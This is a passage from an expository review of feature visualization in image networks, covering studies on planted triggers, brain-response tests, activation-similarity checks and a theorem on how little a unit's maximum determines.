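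The experiment had no group that saw ordinary dataset examples. These would be of little use for finding patches and styles, because a clean dataset contains no photographs with the emoji pasted in. But forks, apples, sandwiches and doughnuts do appear in ordinary photographs, so someone who looked through the images that most activate the "cicada" output might notice the forks without any synthesized images. Casper and colleagues did test 16 heat-map methods on photographs that contained a planted patch, and most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

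It is uncertain how well the results apply to real faults. Planted triggers are usually strongly linked to their class, which makes them easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Choosing from eight options also makes the task easier, since a person who sees vague round shapes may correctly pick the doughnut from a list but would not have named it unprompted.

### Showing optimized images to brains

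Neuroscientists can test an optimized image by measuring the brain's response to it, so no one has to interpret the image. They build a model that predicts a brain's response from the activations of an artificial network, search for the image with the highest predicted response, and show it to the animal or person. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in 2019 with a model based on one layer of a network, and their images drove the recorded responses in V4, an intermediate visual area of the macaque brain.

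Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the idea to people in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They worked in four steps:

1. Show film clips to people in the scanner, and run the same clips through Inception V3, a successor of GoogLeNet.
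2. Reduce the activations from its layers to about 78,000 numbers per frame, and fit a linear model that predicts each voxel's response from them.
3. Treat the prediction for a voxel, or the average for a whole region, as the unit to maximize. Search for 2,500 rounds with Fourier coordinates and random transformations.
4. Show the images for whole regions to people in the scanner, and measure the response.

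Before the last step, the images already matched what neuroscientists know. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that those voxels cover. Images for face-responsive areas contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene-responsive areas contained streets and buildings.

The scanner test covered five regions. In each of two people, four of the five regions each responded more to the images made for it than to the images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant for the face-, body- and scene-selective regions in the first person but only for the face region in the second. The team then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three regions, including the face and body regions, responded significantly more to their own images.

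The result is good evidence that this search, with its priors, found patterns that the model and the brain share, because a picture that merely exploited accidents of Inception V3 would not be expected to excite the matching part of a brain. But the experiment only compared images optimized for different regions. It doesn't show that these images excite a region more than the best photographs would, or that they teach researchers something photographs could not. A more exploratory finding was that the images for a patch of voxels outside the established regions looked like upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart say this still needs to be confirmed by an experiment.

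### A layout that the photographs did not make obvious

The clearest recent case for optimized images over dataset examples is Szokalski and Modrzejewski's *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026). They studied the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, and searched for images that activate features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one of its layers. The model works on a compressed version of each image, so they optimized that version and converted it into a picture at the end. A feature can behave differently early and late in noise removal, so they ran a separate search for each of up to three stages at which it was often active.

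The dataset images that most strongly activated feature 9984 shared no object or texture. The optimized images showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every stage and from different random seeds. After seeing these strokes, Szokalski and Modrzejewski noticed that the dataset images were also composed along that diagonal. They concluded that the feature responds to a diagonal composition, which the dataset images alone had not made clear.

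This is plausible, and dataset examples should do badly in this kind of case. Nine photographs share many properties, and viewers tend to look for a common object before they consider the layout. An optimized image need not contain an object, so the layout is easier to notice.

The evidence is still limited. The two researchers judged the images by eye, with no participants, and chose the search settings by how the results looked. While they were adjusting the settings, another feature also produced diagonal strokes, so the procedure might favour such strokes. However, the search began from images that the model had made with the feature artificially strengthened, and these had no consistent diagonal, so the strokes did not come from the starting image. The optimized images also reached activations of 7 to 10.6, whereas the feature normally reached at most 3 to 4, so they show what activates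 it far outside its usual range.

Mirroring the dataset examples from left to right would be a simple test, because it reverses the diagonal and leaves the objects and textures almost unchanged. If the feature responds to the direction of the layout, its activation should fall sharply.

Studies of curve detectors in GoogLeNet used optimized images to suggest what the units detect and other methods to test it. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined units whose optimized images show curves in one orientation. They sorted photographs that excite the units to different degrees, and measured the units' responses to drawn curves whose orientation they controlled. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they studied how the network's weights build these detectors. The case that the units detect curves rests on the agreement between these methods, so it doesn't show how much the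 researchers could have learned from the optimized images alone.

### Why the results differ by task

No direct comparison with participants found that optimized images helped people more than dataset examples did. People were better at choosing which photograph excites a unit when they saw dataset examples, on every network that researchers tested with both, and they did about equally well with either in the covering task. The cases in favour of optimized images either had no group with dataset examples, as with the planted triggers, or had no participants, as with the diagonal layout.

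Even so, the pattern is fairly consistent with the arguments for each method. Dataset examples do well when people must predict responses to similar photographs, because whatever usually appears with the feature helps them predict. Their advantage shrinks when people must judge which part of a photograph matters. It should disappear when the dataset lacks the relevant content, as with a pasted emoji, or when the examples share too many properties for a viewer to pick out the right one.

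Optimized images can help in those last two situations, but only if the prior allows the relevant content to appear. Such an image is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing photographs and measuring the unit's response. Showing both kinds of image together seems to add little by itself, since the mixture did no better than either kind alone in the covering task.

A sharper comparison would use new photographs that separate what excites a unit from what usually appears with it. For the unit excited by a bird on a branch, people would choose between a bird in the open sky and a branch without a bird. If the top photographs all show both, they give no reason to prefer one, while a faithful optimized image should show which of the two matters. The covering task comes close to this, but its squares often hide part of each. If optimized images did not help people more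 than photographs on such pairs, their main claimed advantage would be in doubt. The reason might be that people misread the optimized images, or that networks process them differently from photographs.

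## Whether networks process optimized images as they process photographs

Researchers can test whether a network processes optimized images as it processes photographs by running both through the network and comparing the activations in each layer. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this for an ordinary classifier in *Don't trust your eyes*. In roughly the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for a class's optimized images were about as different from those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of other classes were.

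### The activation-similarity check

Photographs of cats share features such as paws and fur, so they should activate partly the same neurons on the way to the output. If an optimized image shows what the "cat" unit responds to in photographs, it should activate many of those neurons too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, using the search method of Olah and his coauthors. They chose the units of the last layer because the training labels determine what each of these units should respond to, whereas nobody knows the right answer for a hidden unit. The check has five steps:

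1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten optimized images for each.
2. Run them through the network together with photographs from ImageNet's validation set, leaving out photographs that the network classifies wrongly.
3. Record the activations at each of 138 layers and sub-layers.
4. In each layer, compute the Spearman correlation for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimized image of its class.
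5. Average the correlations for each kind of pair, then rescale them so that different-class photographs score 0 and same-class photographs score 1.

The Spearman correlation compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose a layer has five neurons. One cat photograph gives them activations of 0.1, 3, 0.5, 8 and 2, and another gives 0.2, 5, 0.1, 6 and 1. The order is almost the same, so the correlation is 0.9. An optimized image that gives 9, 1, 4, 20 and 0 has a correlation of only 0.1 with the first photograph, although all three images excite the fourth neuron most.

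The rescaled score is

(r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff),

where r_opt, r_same and r_diff are the average correlations for the optimized images, the same-class photographs and the different-class photographs. If these are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.1. If r_same is only 0.22, the score is 0.5 for the same optimized images, so the scale exaggerates small differences in layers where the two baselines are close. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers in which the baselines differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers. They also used only a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years at three correlations per second.

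The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but they object that the mismatch continues into the middle layers, where Olah and his coauthors had described units that respond to parts of objects.

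### What passing or failing would establish

Geirhos and colleagues present the check as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Their example is a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit ignores the cow. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, but they can contain the same kind of incidental content. A learned prior that produces realistic images could therefore do well on the check and still mislead a viewer about the unit.

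A failure shows that the optimized image reaches its high activation through a different pattern of intermediate activations than photographs do, so it is not a reliable guide to how the network recognizes photographs of the class. Geirhos and colleagues go further and conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion from ten classes, one network and one search method, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

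The correlation also counts every neuron in a layer equally, including neurons that have no influence on the class score. Photographs of one class often share a background, so they activate some of the same background neurons. An optimized image without that background would correlate less with the photographs even if it contained everything the unit uses. If the correlation included the relevance weighting that Görgün and colleagues used in *VITAL*, it would show how much of the mismatch involves activations that matter to the class.

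Another possible explanation is that networks process any unfamiliar image differently from ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other inside the network than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of dataset does not remove the similarity within a class.

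However, this control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the main check compares an unfamiliar kind of picture with photographs. Drawings of cats would be a closer control. If they also scored near 0 against photographs of cats, the check would mainly detect that an image is not a photograph, and a low score would be weaker evidence about whether the picture is informative.

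Strong activation is a poor sign of photograph-like processing in other models too. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized an input to raise a model's predicted response in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. The optimized input raised the prediction about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The search found a point that matches the model's face-related directions more closely than photographs can, and the paper cautions that the model is not treating the input as a face in any everyday sense.

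### Stronger priors

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check on Inception-V1 using Pearson correlations. Conventional optimized images again matched photographs poorly, but images from the paper's own method matched photographs of the class better than the photographs matched one another.

The method starts the search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for the image x with the largest value of

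a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

where τ is a random crop with added noise and h is the list of activations in an early layer. The first term raises the unit's activation, and the second keeps the early activations close to those of the photograph. The search uses Fourier coordinates and averages over 16 random crops per step. For the check, the team took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes and moved each one further towards its own class for 100 steps. They left out comparisons between an image and its own starting photograph, which would have been similar for a trivial reason.

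Starting from a photograph was not enough without the penalty. With λ = 0, the activations drifted away from those of photographs and towards those of conventional optimized images. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and a moderate penalty did best overall. The good early-layer scores are partly a direct result of the penalty, which holds those activations near a real photograph's. The later-layer scores are therefore better evidence of whether the network processes the images as it processes photographs.

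A simple model predicts that an artificial image can resemble photographs of a class more than the photographs resemble each other. If the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and an individual part of equal variance, the activations for two photographs have a correlation of 0.5. The common part alone has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the activations for each photograph. An image that strengthens the common part can therefore score above 1 on the rescaled measure without being more natural than a photograph.

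These images also depend more on the photograph than conventional ones do, which changes what they can explain. *Feature Accentuation* gives the example of a photograph of an iguana, altered towards the classes whose outputs it inhibited most, including "school bus". The picture changed markedly, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original. The paper therefore recommends showing the changes only where the unit already responds to the original photograph. It also warns that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. In its test of people's predictions, accuracy was 58.4% with these images, 55.9% with a dataset example and 50.3% with neither. The task favoured the new method, because it used photographs that excite a unit but that the network represents differently from the unit's top example.

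Evidence on other strong priors comes mostly from different measures. MACO's plausibility score, for instance, also uses activations in intermediate layers, but it measures the distance to the nearest photograph and does not show where in the network the two kinds of image diverge. Görgün and colleagues fed pictures optimized for particular classes back into the network used to generate them. ResNet50 assigned only 29.43% of its MACO pictures and 21.30% of its Fourier pictures to the intended class. It classified the MACO picture for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. These searches maximize only one logit, so other logits can rise even more.

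They also plotted activations from the layer before the output for five dog breeds, using t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. Photographs formed one cluster per breed. The Fourier pictures all landed on a single point away from the photographs, while the *VITAL* pictures fell in the middle of the right clusters. DeepInversion's pictures also fell in the right clusters, although people could hardly recognize a dog in them. A picture can therefore produce activations similar to those of photographs without looking like a photograph to a person.

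Both *VITAL* and DeepInversion optimize images to produce activations similar to those of photographs, so a good position on this map is close to what they optimize for. It would still not guarantee passing the check of Geirhos and colleagues, which compares activations position by position, because *VITAL* matches the sorted activations in each channel and ignores their positions.

### How little a maximum determines

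Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer could conclude if the search always found the true maximum. They treat a unit as a function f that takes d pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer sees the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both activation values, and may use any rule based on them to predict f(x) for a new image x.

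A viewer who always guesses the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that, for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any function of such a kind and any rule, another function of the same kind has the same visualization, and the rule is wrong about it somewhere by at least half the range.

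An image with a single pixel value, x, is enough for the proof. Suppose two activation functions both reach their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The second climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. At x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction based only on these extremes is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

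Both functions are made of straight pieces and never decrease, so knowing that the unit has these properties does not help the viewer tell the functions apart. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network does not help either, because a large enough network can represent any such function exactly. Knowing that the network was trained also does not help, because the theorem allows any training data and each function is the best fit to some data. The table gives the results for the kinds of function Geirhos and colleagues considered.

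| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict its activation, even roughly | Can tell whether the activation is nearer the highest or the lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Part of a neural network | No | No |
| Part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| Slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| Made of straight pieces | No | No |
| Never decreases, or never increases | No | No |
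| Convex | No | No |
| Linear, several inputs | No | No |
| Linear, one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

Predictions from optimized images can still be accurate, but the proof shows that their accuracy is not guaranteed. For convex functions, which never rise above the straight line between two of their points, the guaranteed limit on the error falls from half the function's range to a quarter, which is still too large for a useful prediction. A limit on the slope helps only if it forces the function to use more than half the distance between its lowest and highest points to climb from its minimum to its maximum. The two functions in the proof make this climb in exactly half the distance, so a stricter limit rules them out. Adversarial training tends to lower a network's slopes, so there is some theoretical reason to expect more reliable images from robust networks.

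The row for linear functions of several inputs may be the most surprising, since linear functions are so simple. Take an image with two pixel values, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

f(a, b) = 0.99a + 0.01b and g(a, b) = 0.01a + 0.99b.

Units f and g both have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1). If the pixels are grey levels, an all-black image minimizes both units and an all-white image maximizes both, so their visualizations are identical. Yet at (1, 0), f gives 0.99 and g gives 0.01. A viewer who guesses 0.5 for that input is off by 0.49 for each unit, and any other guess is off by more for one of them. The images show that both pixels raise the activation, but not that each unit depends almost entirely on one pixel.

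The published proof uses functions with extremes at (0, 1) and (1, 0). It treats a linear function of two inputs as fully recoverable if its minimum is at (0, 0), but f and g show that this is wrong when the maximum is at (1, 1). Correcting this makes the negative result slightly broader.

A regularizer can restore the missing information in this case. With a penalty on squared pixel values, the optimal image is proportional to the unit's weights, as it was for the four-pixel classifier, so the pictures for f and g differ. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make linear units predictable. A prior can therefore make a picture more informative as well as easier to recognize, although no comparable result holds for deep networks in general.

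### The worst case and trained networks

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that, for any way of reading the pictures, some function would mislead the reader, but it does not show that trained networks contain many such functions. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training would never produce. They leave open how often training on real data leads to such functions. Answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

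The table's row for trained networks is weaker than it appears for the same reason. It allows any training data, while the networks in this literature learned from photographs. The disagreement in the proof also occurs halfway between the least and the most exciting image. For a real unit, that would be an equal blend of two strange pictures, and a researcher may care only about photographs. One could construct functions that disagree on photographs instead, but the theorem gives no reason to think training would find them.

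If the standard is a guarantee, the argument also counts against more than optimized images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that it extends to dataset examples, because two functions can agree on their top five or ten images and behave very differently close to them. It also applies to a classifier's accuracy on a test set, which guarantees nothing about the next photograph without an assumption about where the photographs come from. People still rely on test sets because that assumption is often reasonable. For optimized images, the corresponding question is whether units trained on photographs are regular enough that an image maximizing a unit's response is a good guide to the rest of its behavior.

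Some evidence suggests that networks process optimized images partly as they process photographs, since people who saw optimized images predicted better than chance which photograph excites a unit. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with their argument that a way of interpreting the images that works for some units must fail for other functions with the same images. They add that viewers currently can't know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. But the functions for which viewers fail need not occur in any trained network, so experiments are needed to find out whether viewers make these errors in practice.

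Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people understand units better when the units behave more linearly, as they should if simple functions are easier to understand from their maxima. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started the search from each of 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients of successive steps, which would be zero for a linear unit. They compared these angles with how well people had understood the same units in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were easier to understand (Spearman correlation −0.36, p = 0.001).

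The correlation weakened when Geirhos and colleagues included all 512 steps. A different measure of linearity, the distance of the search path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02, p = 0.86). Since only one measure supported the theory, and only for the first steps, this is a lead for further research more than a confirmation. They also call it preliminary.

### Exploration and confirmation

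Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimized images for exploration but not for confirmation. When a picture is used only to suggest what a unit might detect, a misleading one wastes some time, because the next test will contradict it. When the picture is itself the evidence, a misleading one leads to a false conclusion. They also recommend viewing optimized images alongside dataset examples and the results of other methods, and they advise anyone who proposes a new method to run the similarity check.

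The advice matters most when the viewer did not train the network. A model's owner can alter its visualizations while leaving its behaviour on photographs nearly unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider optimized images unreliable for outside audits, such as those by a regulator. An owner can also manipulate dataset examples, so they do not fully solve the problem.

Defenders of the method can point out that "Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) called it one building block among several tools and said it would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. That answers the complaint that a single picture leaves much undetermined. It is a weaker answer to the similarity check, because the same article claimed that optimization separates the causes of a network's behaviour from mere correlations. If an optimized image excites a unit through intermediate activations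 that photographs rarely produce, it shows something that causes high activation, but possibly not what causes it in photographs.

Fel's thesis combines two tools, CRAFT and MACO. CRAFT extracts concepts, which are directions in activation space, from a network's activations and estimates how important each one is for a class. MACO then produces a picture of each concept. Fel built an interactive demonstration of this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet. The importance estimates help show how much the network uses a concept when it classifies photographs, which a picture cannot show. They do not make the picture more faithful, so an important concept could still have a misleading picture.

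Fel reports that heat maps were good enough to reveal biases in simpler tasks but were of little use to people in complex, realistic ones. He suggests this is because the maps show which parts of an image the network relies on, but not what it detects there. Pictures of concepts are meant to provide that missing information.

*Probing the Probes*, a recent paper, uses optimized images as one of several checks on directions in activation space that were trained to represent six concepts, including pool table, boat and horse. It describes the images as hard to interpret in places, but reports that they show exaggerated features of the intended concepts and agree with the photographs that best match each direction. It concludes only that this suggests a degree of alignment. This caution is appropriate because viewers who know that a direction should represent boats are likely to find something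 boat-like in an ambiguous picture. Asking people to match unlabeled images to the six concepts would show how much of the agreement depends on knowing the intended concept.
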